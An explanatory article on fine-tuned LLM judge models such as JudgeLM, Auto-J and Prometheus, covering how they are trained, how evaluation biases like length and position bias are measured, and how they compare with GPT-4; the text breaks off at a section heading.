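# Fine-tuned judge models: does specialist training remove evaluation biases or pass them on?

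## What is a specialist judge model, and what counts as a bias in one?

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. It receives a question with one or more answers, and it returns a score or a choice between them. Any capable chat model can do this from a prompt, and a general-purpose model used this way is a *prompted judge*. A *specialist judge* is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on a collection of graded answers. They usually start from an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers use judges to rank models, and developers also use them to train models by rewarding the answers that the judge rates highly. A judge that favors long or confident answers can therefore distort a ranking and make models trained with it long-winded or overconfident.

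### Why models grade models

A short program can check whether a model picked option C, but not whether it wrote a good travel post about Hawaii. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they fail when many different answers would be good. People can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could replace human graders. They compared its choices with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another.

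GPT-4 then became the usual judge. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, listed three problems with it: nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model, users had no control over version changes, and grading four models in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, added privacy, since every graded text has to pass through another company's servers. Without fine-tuning, open models were not good enough to replace the proprietary ones. In early trials by Kim and colleagues, even the largest open model, with 70 billion parameters, was worse at grading by a custom rubric. Researchers therefore fine-tuned small open models for grading. The first of these specialist judges were PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, most of them trained on verdicts from OpenAI's models.

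Three years on, reproducibility has become a more pressing complaint. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, the snapshot against which Huang and colleagues measured the early specialist judges. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the comparison. Privacy is still a concern, and *From Text to Voice* (2026) tested open Qwen3 models as judges for organisations that cannot send customer data to an outside provider.

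The argument from cost is much weaker. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) paid $0.47 for 1,000 English verdicts from the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash and $0.74 for the same number from Skywork-Critic-70B, a specialist judge. Their cheapest option, at $0.25, was Gemma 4 31B, an open model with a good prompt and no judge training, and it agreed with human votes as often as Gemini did. Someone who only wants a cheap, open judge therefore no longer needs a specialist one. Specialist training is now justified only if it makes the verdicts better or less biased.

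### What a judge returns, and how it learns to

A *pairwise* judge sees two answers and picks the better one, while a *pointwise* judge sees one answer and scores it, say from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise judging scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and that a pointwise score can miss a small difference between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

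Judges also differ in the form of their output. A *generative judge* writes its verdict as text, with or without an explanation. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the pairwise case as

$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \longrightarrow (C, \hat{V})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the answers, $C$ is an optional explanation and $\hat{V}$ is the verdict. A *reward model* writes nothing. It maps a question and one answer to a single number, and whoever uses it compares the numbers. Since it reads each answer separately, the order of the answers cannot affect it.

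Developers train generative judges in three main ways, all of which can start from pairs of answers where the right verdict is known. Singh and colleagues, for example, took mathematics problems with reference solutions and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the judge could not learn to choose by a model's style.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a stronger teacher model grades the pairs and writes out its reasoning. The developers keep the outputs that reach the right verdict and train the judge to reproduce them word by word.

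*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) also uses the teacher's failures. Each training example pairs a judgment that has the right verdict with one that has the wrong verdict, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

*Reinforcement learning* can train a judge without the teacher's explanations, using pairs whose correct verdict is known. The judge produces several judgments of the same pair, a program checks each verdict against the correct one, and training makes the rewarded judgments more likely. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a right verdict earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and output in the wrong format lost half a point.

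### Bias and error

A wrong verdict is not necessarily a biased one. Zhou and colleagues begin from what a judge should do. Let $I$ be the instruction, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of answers, and $C$ the context of the judgment, which covers such things as the order of the answers or a remark about what other people prefer. (This $C$ has nothing to do with the explanation in the formula above.) Let $Q(I, R_i)$ be the quality of answer $R_i$ for the task. An ideal verdict $J$ depends on quality alone:

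$$J(I, \mathcal{R}, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\})$$

Real judges behave more like this:

$$J(I, \mathcal{R}, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\}, \{Z_i\}, C)$$

Here $Z_i$ stands for attributes of the answer that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone or layout. A *judgment bias* is a systematic change in the verdict when $Z_i$ or $C$ changes but quality stays the same. A *judgment error* is a wrong estimate of $Q$ because the judge lacks the necessary knowledge or reasoning ability.

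Two cases from the same paper show the difference between an error and a bias. In the first, a judge compares two answers for the square root of 36. One model answers 6 and another answers 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that prefers 7 has made an error, because it missed a false statement, and no stylistic feature is needed to explain the mistake. In the second, two answers disagree about whether 0.9 is larger than 0.11. A judge might correctly pick 0.9 when both answers are plain, but switch to the false answer when it cites the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, volume 4. That is a bias, because the judge could tell which number was larger and the citation changed its verdict.

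So a single wrong verdict is not enough to tell whether the judge was biased or simply made an error. That requires a second verdict on the same pair with the suspect feature removed. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for skipping this step and labeling plain errors as biases, such as "fallacy-oversight bias". The distinction matters a lot for specialist judges because many are small models, which make errors because they have less knowledge. Training them to disregard style would not fix those errors.

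Six biases come up again and again in this literature:

- Length bias (or verbosity bias) is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra words contribute.
- Position bias is a preference for whichever answer stands in a particular place, often the first.
- Concreteness bias is a preference for answers with specific details such as figures and technical terms, even when the details are wrong.
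- Authority bias is a preference for answers that cite sources, real or invented.
- Formatting bias, which Zhou and colleagues call beauty bias, is a preference for headings, bold type and tidy layout.
- Self-preference bias is a judge's preference for its own output; *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gives "self-enhancement bias" as another name for it.

The difficult part of testing for any of these biases is keeping quality constant, because length and layout sometimes do make an answer better. When Zhou and colleagues had a model add attractive formatting to the worse of two replies to "I want to argue with you", the rewrite became a useful guide to debating and was better than the other reply, so their filter removed the pair. Two human annotators then checked 100 test-set pairs that had passed the filter, and judged that the originally better reply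 was still better in 97.

Self-preference is even harder to test for, because it is difficult to rewrite a text in another model's style without changing its quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and that Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave its own a 25% higher one, but they did not call this a bias because their data were limited. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better.

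### Consistent accuracy and the bias sensitivity rate

Position bias is the easiest bias to test for, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of pairs, and Claude-v1 did so for 23.8%. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart, but it made judging in both orders a common precaution.

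*Consistent accuracy* builds the precaution into the score. For a set $P$ of pairs, let $x$ be a pair in one order and $\bar{x}$ the same pair in the other, with $V^*$ as the right verdict and $\hat{V}$ as the judge's. Singh and colleagues define

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \;\wedge\; \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A pair counts only if the judge picks the better answer both times.

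For the other biases Zhou and colleagues introduced the *bias sensitivity rate* (BSR), as part of a benchmark named JudgeBiasBench. The judge first grades the original pairs. It then grades them again after the experimenters have added a misleading feature, for instance by padding the worse answer. With $y_i$ as the right verdict for pair $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}}$ as the judge's verdicts before and after,

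$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i \;\wedge\; \hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}} \neq y_i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i\big]}$$

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right, giving it a *clean accuracy* of 80%. If 20 of those 80 verdicts become wrong after the padding, the BSR is 20/80, or 25%. The calculation leaves out the 20 pairs the judge got wrong from the start, so that its existing errors aren't counted as bias.

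Both measures assume that the right verdict is known, which is a safe assumption for a mathematics problem. But in open conversation the "right" verdict is a human preference, and people disagree. When Lushtaku and colleagues re-judged 200 items from public votes, their agreement with the original voters was 0.2 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Two ways to misread the numbers

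A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict is right half the time. Half of its correct verdicts become wrong on the second grading, whatever feature the experimenters added, so its BSR is about 50% even though no feature influences it. Its consistent accuracy is about 25%, the chance of being right both times. A consistent accuracy of 30% is therefore slightly better than guessing, and a high BSR from a judge with poor clean accuracy may reflect guessing more than bias.

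Milder unsteadiness raises the BSR of good judges too. When Zhou and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, 384 verdicts changed from right to wrong after the features were added, and 291 changed from wrong to right. The BSR counts only the 384. Pure noise would change about as many verdicts in each direction, so only the surplus of 93 changes from right to wrong points to bias.

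A judge that always picks the first answer scores 100% on a test set that always puts the better answer first. The original pairs in JudgeBiasBench's position test are ordered this way, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from the same period as GPT-4, got 83.0% of them right, compared with 69.1% over the whole benchmark. When the order was swapped, 52.8% of its correct verdicts on the position test became wrong. Repeating the test in the same order would not have exposed the problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always favours the first position gives perfectly repeatable verdicts and has the largest possible position bias.

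The table shows the scores three imaginary judges would get, including one that always picks the longer answer. These scores apply if the better answer is longer in half of the original pairs and padding always makes the worse answer the longer one.

| Imaginary judge | Accuracy, better answer always first | Accuracy, random order | Consistent accuracy | BSR when the order is swapped | BSR when the worse answer is padded |
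|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The middle row shows zero for padding because that judge always picks the first answer, so length, citations and layout cannot affect its choice. If a test varied those features but kept the order fixed, the judge would appear perfectly robust. Conversely, judging in both orders does not reveal the length bias in the bottom row, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap.

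## How are specialist judges trained, and what did their makers do about bias?

In 2023, PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus all built their judges in roughly the same way. They collected instructions and answers, had a stronger model grade the answers, put the results into a fixed template, and fine-tuned an open model to reproduce the grades. They dealt with bias mainly by changing the training data, and paid far more attention to the answers' position than to their length, tone or layout.

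### From instructions to a trained judge

Training a judge starts with collecting instructions and answers of varying quality. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took its instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000, and had five open models of about 7 billion parameters each answer them. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) sampled 105,000 tasks from public collections and drew random pairs from the answers of 11 open models. Existing collections can lack enough examples of some kinds of task, so *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) generated new instructions for Themis, a judge offered on Alibaba Cloud. One model wrote questions about a supplied text. For subjects such as mathematics and programming, a model was prompted to act as an examiner and given the topic, difficulty and audience. Five models of very different ability, from the 6-billion-parameter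 ChatGLM3 to GPT-3.5, then answered the questions.

The developers then obtained verdicts from a teacher model. Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on GPT-4's judgments for 100,000 training examples.

A template then specifies what the judge reads and what it writes. The Themis template for scoring a single answer names the type of task, lists its criteria in order of importance, and describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. It then presents the instruction and the answer, followed by the steps for the judge, which must pick the relevant criteria, add any that are missing, score each one, and weigh these scores into an overall score. The template also sets the output layout, with double square brackets around the score so that a program can find it. Each judge has its own template. In those that Huang and colleagues reproduce, JudgeLM has to begin with a line containing only scores,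 while Auto-J compares the answers first and ends with its decision.

Much of what the judge learns is to follow this template. Zhu and colleagues built JudgeLM from Vicuna, an open chat model. Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna did not produce a pair of scores for 77% of their test questions, whereas JudgeLM always produced one. Comparing a specialist judge with its base model therefore measures how well each follows the format as well as how well it judges.

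The last step is supervised fine-tuning. Let $x$ be the filled-in template and $y$ the teacher's output, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ Training adjusts the judge's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The loss falls as the judge gives a higher probability to exactly what the teacher wrote. It has no term for whether the verdict was right, or for why the teacher reached it. If the teacher leans toward longer answers, a judge that learns to lean the same way gets a lower loss. That leaves the training examples as the obvious place to intervene.

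### Whose verdicts the judges learned

PandaLM was trained on labels from GPT-3.5 and JudgeLM on labels from GPT-4. For Auto-J, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, started with public datasets in which people had chosen between two answers. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and wrote a critique of each, guided by 332 handwritten criteria for 58 types of task. Li and colleagues discarded every pair on which GPT-4's judgment differed from the human label. They kept at most 100 pairs per type of task, which left 3,436.

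Auto-J's training labels reflect both GPT-4's judgments and people's. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes Auto-J as "distilled from GPT-4", and GPT-4 did write all the critiques, but its verdicts on pairs were kept only if they matched a human verdict. This filter should remove many verdicts that came from a GPT-4 bias people don't have, but it can't remove a bias they share. It also didn't affect the 960 single answers in the training data, which only GPT-4 rated.

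Prometheus reversed the usual order of work by starting with a score and having GPT-4 write an answer to fit it. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 scoring rubrics, each describing one criterion and what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics and wrote 20 instructions for each. It then wrote five answers to every instruction, one for each score, along with matching feedback. An answer that GPT-4 writes to earn a 2 may not have much in common with the poor answers that weaker models produce when simply asked to follow the instruction.

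*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk et al., 2024) reused this material for pairwise judging. Five answers make ten possible pairs. In each pair, the answer with the higher intended score was treated as the better one, and GPT-4 only had to write new feedback comparing the two.

| Judge | Base model | Training data | Source of the verdicts | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA 7B, Llama 2 70B | 300,000 pairs | GPT-3.5 | Pairwise |
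| JudgeLM | Vicuna 7B, 13B, 33B | 100,000 pairs | GPT-4 | Pairwise, with a score for each answer |
| Auto-J | Llama 2 Chat 13B | 3,436 pairs and 960 single answers | GPT-4; for pairs, only where it matched a human label | Both |
| Prometheus | Llama 2 Chat 7B, 13B | 100,000 single answers | GPT-4, which wrote each answer to fit a score | Pointwise |
| Prometheus 2 | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | The Prometheus data and 200,000 pairs made from it | The intended scores | Both |
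| Themis | Qwen 2 | 10,000 single answers and 5,000 pairs | GPT-4 | Both |

### Swapping the order of the answers

GPT-3.5's verdict often changed when the two answers swapped positions, so Wang and colleagues removed every training example on which its two verdicts conflicted. The method is simple, but the deleted examples were probably the close calls, which would leave PandaLM trained mostly on easy pairs.

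Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues instead added a copy of each training pair with the answers swapped and the verdict rewritten to match, so a win for answer 1 became a win for answer 2. Zhu and colleagues call this *swap augmentation*. Each position then wins equally often across the training set, so a judge cannot lower its loss by favoring one.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a 7B judge trained on only 3,500 examples. They had it judge every test pair in both orders and counted how often the verdict stayed the same, shifted toward whichever answer came first, or shifted toward whichever came second. An unchanged verdict can still be wrong, so this is a weaker measure than consistent accuracy. The table gives their results and those for two other techniques, which the next part explains. All figures are percentages, and "agreement" means agreement with GPT-4.

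| Change to the 7B judge | Agreement | Same verdict in both orders | Shifts toward first | Shifts toward second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 |
| Swap augmentation | 76.51 | 78.89 | 15.34 | 5.77 |
| Explanation before the scores | 75.54 | 74.39 | 15.05 | 10.56 |
| Reference answer in training and test | 80.15 | 81.23 | 11.55 | 7.22 |
| Reference answer in the test only | 73.09 | 67.75 | 29.44 | 2.81 |
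| Reference answer in training only | 75.69 | 73.40 | 20.89 | 5.71 |
| Reference drop, tested without a reference | 76.86 | 77.13 | 17.30 | 5.57 |
| Reference drop, tested with a reference | 80.35 | 81.24 | 11.48 | 7.28 |

Swap augmentation helped, but even with perfectly balanced training data, the judge still changed its verdict on about a fifth of the pairs, and most of those changes favored the first answer. A larger base model helped more than swapping did. The 33B judge, trained on the same 3,500 examples without swapping, gave the same verdict in both orders 85.2% of the time. More data also helped, and the 7B judge reached 82.6% with 100,000 examples and no swapping.

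When the judge wrote its explanation before the scores, its verdict shifted about as often, but the shifts were divided far more evenly between the two positions. This looked more like inconsistency than a strong preference for the first answer. Zhu and colleagues still kept the scores first, because users can then stop the judge before it writes an explanation. On eight graphics processors, the 7B judge took 3 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs without explanations and 50 minutes with them.

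The full-size judges, trained on 100,000 examples with all the techniques, agreed slightly less with GPT-4 but changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers was swapped. For the 33B judge, agreement fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, while the share of unchanged verdicts rose from 87.9% to 91.4%. The two smaller judges showed the same pattern. The lower agreement may even be a good sign, because GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 85.8% of the time, and a judge that copied it perfectly would have copied its position bias too.

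JudgeLM's remaining bias differs from GPT-4's. When GPT-4 changed its verdict, it favored the second answer slightly more often (8.1% of pairs against 6.1%), but the 33B JudgeLM favored the first (5.6% against 3.1%). At least this part of JudgeLM's behavior must have come from something other than GPT-4's preferences.

Li and colleagues also list reduced position bias among Auto-J's advantages, and a rival team's test supports the claim. Zhu and colleagues ran Auto-J on their own test set, where it gave the same verdict in both orders for 84.3% of pairs, compared with 85.0% for JudgeLM's 13B version, 74.8% for PandaLM and 68.9% for GPT-3.5. Auto-J was trained on fewer than 5,000 distinct examples, which suggests that a judge can do well on position bias without a very large dataset.

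### Reference answers and written rubrics

Zhu and colleagues name two other biases, knowledge bias and format bias. Knowledge bias is a judge's failure on questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, which counts as a judgment error under the definitions used here. Their remedy, *reference support*, is to put a correct or model answer into the template. GPT-4 judged all the examples again with these references, and its scores and judgments changed for most of them. Zhu and colleagues then trained the judge on the new verdicts. As the table shows, a 7B judge with references in both training and testing agreed with GPT-4 more often and was much less sensitive to the order of the answers, presumably because it could rely on the reference more and on position less.

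The gain depended on using the same format in training and evaluation. When Zhu and colleagues gave a reference to a judge that had trained without one, its agreement fell below the starting point and its shifts toward the first answer rose from 19.8% to 29.4% of pairs. The reference contained useful information, but its unfamiliar template apparently made the judge more biased. Zhu and colleagues call this format bias. *Reference drop* addresses it by removing the reference from a random portion of the training examples and using GPT-4's reference-free verdict for those. One judge can then work with or without a reference, with no loss of agreement. Whether specialist judges cope with formats their makers did not plan for is a separate question.

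Kim and colleagues gave the first Prometheus more reference material, so that a small judge wouldn't have to solve the task and work out what matters before grading. Each input includes a reference answer worth 5 points and a rubric for one criterion, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. They tested the 7B Prometheus with one component removed at a time and measured the correlation with GPT-4's scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On rubrics the judge had not seen, the correlation fell from 0.847 to 0.745 without the rubric, 0.673 when the judge was trained on scores without written feedback, and 0.626 without the reference answer.

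The rubric tells the judge what to look at, which might reduce the influence of irrelevant features. A higher correlation with GPT-4 can't show whether it does, because GPT-4 may respond to the same features. Kim and colleagues also took two direct precautions in the training data. They kept lengths uniform across the five scores so that length would not predict quality, and they included exactly 20,000 examples of each score so that the judge would not learn to favor a particular number. Their component-by-component test left both precautions in place, so it doesn't show how much either one helped.

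Fine-tuning may also have made Prometheus too critical. Annotators preferred its written feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. They rejected Prometheus's feedback mainly for being too critical and GPT-4's mainly for being too general. Kim and colleagues suspect that training a model only to evaluate makes it habitually critical. A uniformly harsh standard would not change how a pointwise judge ranks models, but it would make the judge's absolute scores misleading.

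A judge trained to rely on a reference answer may do badly without one. When Kim, Suk and colleagues removed the reference, the larger Prometheus 2's correlation with human scores on FLASK, a set of 200 test prompts with detailed rubrics, fell from 0.555 to 0.411. GPT-4's fell from 0.679 to 0.616. The base model, which lacked the specialist training, hardly changed, going from 0.386 to 0.377. Prometheus 2 still did better than its base model, but it lost most of its advantage. Its best results therefore apply to users who can supply a good reference answer.

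References may not always be worth supplying, either. Hu and colleagues found that references improved Themis's judgments on closed questions, such as those with one right answer, but had a negligible or even harmful effect on open-ended ones. This may be because an open-ended question can have many good answers, and the judge marks some down just for differing from the reference. Open-ended questions are also where people most need a model as judge.

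### Merging two judges into one

A developer who wants a judge for both formats can train it on single answers and pairs together, but Kim, Suk and colleagues found that this made the scoring worse. When the base model was Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, a judge trained only to score single answers had an average correlation of 0.625 with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks. The average was 0.595 for a judge trained on both formats.

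They therefore trained a separate judge for each format and combined the two sets of weights. In the simplest version,

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

where $\theta_d$ are the weights of the pointwise judge, $\theta_p$ those of the pairwise judge, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Both judges started from the same base model, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. They tried several variants, and the one they preferred first discards a random part of the changes made by fine-tuning and enlarges the rest to compensate. The merged judge had a correlation of 0.670. Its pairwise verdicts matched human choices 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% after joint training and 74.6% for Mixtral with no judge training at all.

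Averaging alone does not explain the improvement. When Kim, Suk and colleagues merged two 7B judges that had learned the same format from different random starting points, the result was slightly worse than a single judge. They can't say why merging judges trained on different formats works. Their best guess is that the two tasks are similar enough to combine but too different to learn together.

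The Prometheus 2 paper presents merging as a way to get one versatile judge and claims that it also makes the judge more robust. To test this, the researchers had judges score the two answers in a pair separately and counted the answer with the higher score as the judge's choice. On human choices from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, Auto-J's accuracy dropped from 69.1% in the pairwise format to 48.1% with separate scores. The larger Prometheus 2 dropped from 72.0% to 61.7%, and GPT-4 from 79.9% to 68.0%. A tie between the separate scores counts as a mistake, so part of each drop may simply be due to a coarse scale.

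Prometheus 2 also did well on transitivity. A judge that prefers B to A and C to B should also prefer C to A. On data of the kind Prometheus 2 had trained on, the 7B version passed this check 97.6% of the time, compared with 95.7% for GPT-4 and 87.1% for Mistral 7B without judge training. Prometheus 2 did less well on consistency when repeating the same judgment three times. On FLASK, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.698 for Mixtral to 0.787 after judge training, but GPT-4 scored 0.836 and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, scored 0.898. Kim, Suk and colleagues conclude that judge training makes repeated scores only slightly steadier and that the size of the base model matters more.

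None of these checks would expose a length bias, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer could pass them all. Kim, Suk and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that answer A and answer B each won 100,000 times, which removes one incentive for position bias. But their robustness tests mainly measure consistency.

### Can a small judge beat its teacher?

The makers argue that a small open judge can match a large closed one and give steadier verdicts. The most impressive evidence is JudgeLM's result on the PandaLM test set, which contains 999 pairs labeled by three human experts. The 33B JudgeLM agreed with the human labels on 75.2% of the pairs, although it had not trained on PandaLM's data. GPT-4, its teacher, agreed on 66.5%. JudgeLM's verdicts were also steadier when the order of the answers changed, so it looks better than its teacher on both agreement and consistency.

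A plausible explanation is that some of the teacher's mistakes are random, and a student trained on 100,000 of its verdicts can learn only what is regular in them. The random mistakes tend to cancel out, so the student learns a cleaner version of the teacher's standard. But a bias is regular by definition, so the student can learn it as easily as it learns good judgment, unless the developers change the data to prevent it. Swap augmentation prevents the student from learning position bias, but adding more verdicts from the same teacher would not prevent it from learning biases about length or tone.

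The comparison on the PandaLM test set also somewhat disadvantaged GPT-4. Wang and colleagues, who produced its score, showed it each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its verdicts conflicted. The human experts had called only 105 of the 999 pairs ties, so most of GPT-4's conflicts probably counted as mistakes. It is fair to penalize position bias this way, but GPT-4's score of 66.5% therefore reflects that bias as well as its ability to recognize a good answer.

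Wang and colleagues call the 7B version of PandaLM comparable to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it matched the human labels on 59.3% of pairs, compared with 63.0% for GPT-3.5 and 66.5% for GPT-4. The 70B version reached 66.9%, ahead of GPT-4 by about four pairs out of 999. Training with reasons and reference answers was essential. A 7B version that learned only to output win, lose or tie got 47.25%, exactly what a constant verdict of "response 2" would have scored. The 7B judge was still good enough for its intended job of choosing training settings for other models. Human graders compared models trained with the settings it chose against the same models trained with Alpaca's standard settings. On average, out of 170 answers, they found 79.8 better and 25.2 worse.

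Zhu and colleagues also report agreement of more than 90%, and note that people agree with one another at most 82% of the time on MT-Bench. The exact figure, 90.1%, is for the 33B judge without the techniques against bias. More importantly, it measures how well the judge learned to reproduce GPT-4's judgments on examples like those in the training data, which is very different from two people agreeing independently.

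Kim and colleagues report that Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. They tested this on 45 items, each with a reference answer, and left out mathematics and coding. On larger sets of test questions from other sources, the 13B Prometheus had correlations of only about 0.47 with GPT-4's scores, while an earlier GPT-4 snapshot had 0.79 to 0.86. Prometheus 2 closed much of the gap with GPT-4. Its larger version matched human choices on 85.5% of pairs in HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where GPT-4 scored 91.0%. It beat GPT-4 on the test set made in the same way as its training data. On the human-labeled test set built for Auto-J, it led GPT-4 when each answer was scored separately and ties were included (58.4% against 52.8%), but trailed when the two answers were compared directly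 and ties were excluded (80.0% against 83.1%). In Li and colleagues' own run of that test, where judges compared the answers directly and could also call a tie, Auto-J agreed with people 55.0% of the time, compared with 42.7% for GPT-3.5-based ChatGPT and 62.3% for GPT-4.

In 2025, Hu and colleagues reported that their judge model Themis came close to GPT-4 on data like its training data and did slightly worse on other data. They estimate that it has less than 1% of GPT-4's parameters. But training on more of GPT-4's judgments did not reliably improve it. They attribute this to flaws in the model-generated data and propose selecting examples by how difficult they are to follow. They also recommend training with varied, user-written evaluation prompts so that the judge memorizes less.

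If a judge is limited by its teacher's verdicts, one alternative is to train it without them. *Self-Judge* presents its method as the first attempt to train a judge without scores from GPT-4. This removes one known source of inherited preferences, though the judge still inherits preferences from its base model.

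## Are specialist judges more biased than general models asked to judge?

In independent tests, the specialist judges of 2023 and 2024 were consistently much easier to mislead than large general models. But the general models are also bigger and mostly newer, so judge training may not be the reason. Comparing a specialist with its own base model is fairer. In the few such comparisons available, some specialists were less sensitive to misleading features than their base models, and others were more sensitive.

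### Early results on LLMBar

The first specialist judges were tested mostly for agreement with the teacher model and sensitivity to answer order. LLMBar (Zeng et al., 2023) tests whether a judge can reject an answer that looks good but is wrong. It has one set of ordinary answer pairs (Natural) and four adversarial sets (Neighbor, GPTInst, GPTOut and Manual) in which the wrong answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent.

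Huang and colleagues tested four specialist judges and GPT-4 on all five sets. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right, where guessing would give 50%.

| Test set | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 76.6 |
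| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 75.0 |

On the Neighbor set, JudgeLM picked the wrong answer for 77% of the pairs, far more often than it would have by guessing, so something about the wrong answers must have made it more likely to choose them. The other three specialists did no better.

LLMBar doesn't show how much of this is bias in the strict sense, because it has no second version of each pair without the attractive features. The specialists were also weak on ordinary pairs, where Prometheus scored barely above chance. GPT-4 also scored almost 30 points lower on the Neighbor set than on the Natural set.

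These results also can't show what fine-tuning contributed, because Huang and colleagues did not run the specialists' base models on LLMBar. The specialists' small size could also explain their low scores, but probably not completely. They also fine-tuned a judge from DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that picks an answer without writing any text. This judge beat all four specialists on every adversarial set, although it still scored below 50% on three of them.

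### How JudgeBiasBench adds misleading features

The pairs in JudgeBiasBench, the 2026 benchmark for which Zhou and colleagues devised the BSR, come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection in which people chose the better of two answers. Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each of twelve biases. Except in the length test, they left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. They then added the features in five ways:

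- For seven features of the writing, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, rewrote both answers. It added the feature to the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one. The seven are length, citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone, flattery or agreement with the user, an emotional tone, and concrete detail.
- For gender and race bias, they put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer.
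- For bandwagon bias, which means following a supposed majority, they added a remark that most people preferred the worse answer.
- For "superficial reflection" bias, they put the better answer first and inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" before the worse one, so that it looked like a correction.
- For position bias, they moved the worse answer from second place to first.

Taking a feature away from one answer and giving it to the other is a severe test, because few real pairs have all the citations or all the confidence in the worse answer. The BSR will therefore usually be higher than the share of everyday verdicts that a bias makes wrong.

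Rewriting can also change which answer is better. Zhou and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, rejudge all the pairs with rewritten answers or identity statements, and kept only those where it agreed with the original human choice. This left between 291 and 397 of the 500 pairs for each of these nine biases. All 500 pairs remained for the bandwagon, reflection and position tests, which did not change the answers themselves. The total was 4,504 pairs. In the human check of 100 rewritten pairs, the annotators found the intended feature in 95. Flattery was the hardest to add, with 13 successes out of 16.

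The filter may favor strong general models. For nine of the twelve biases, the test includes only pairs that one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged correctly with the misleading feature already in place. Other large prompted judges probably find many of these pairs easy too, but a specialist whose weaknesses differ from Gemini's does not have this advantage.

### The comparison of 18 judges

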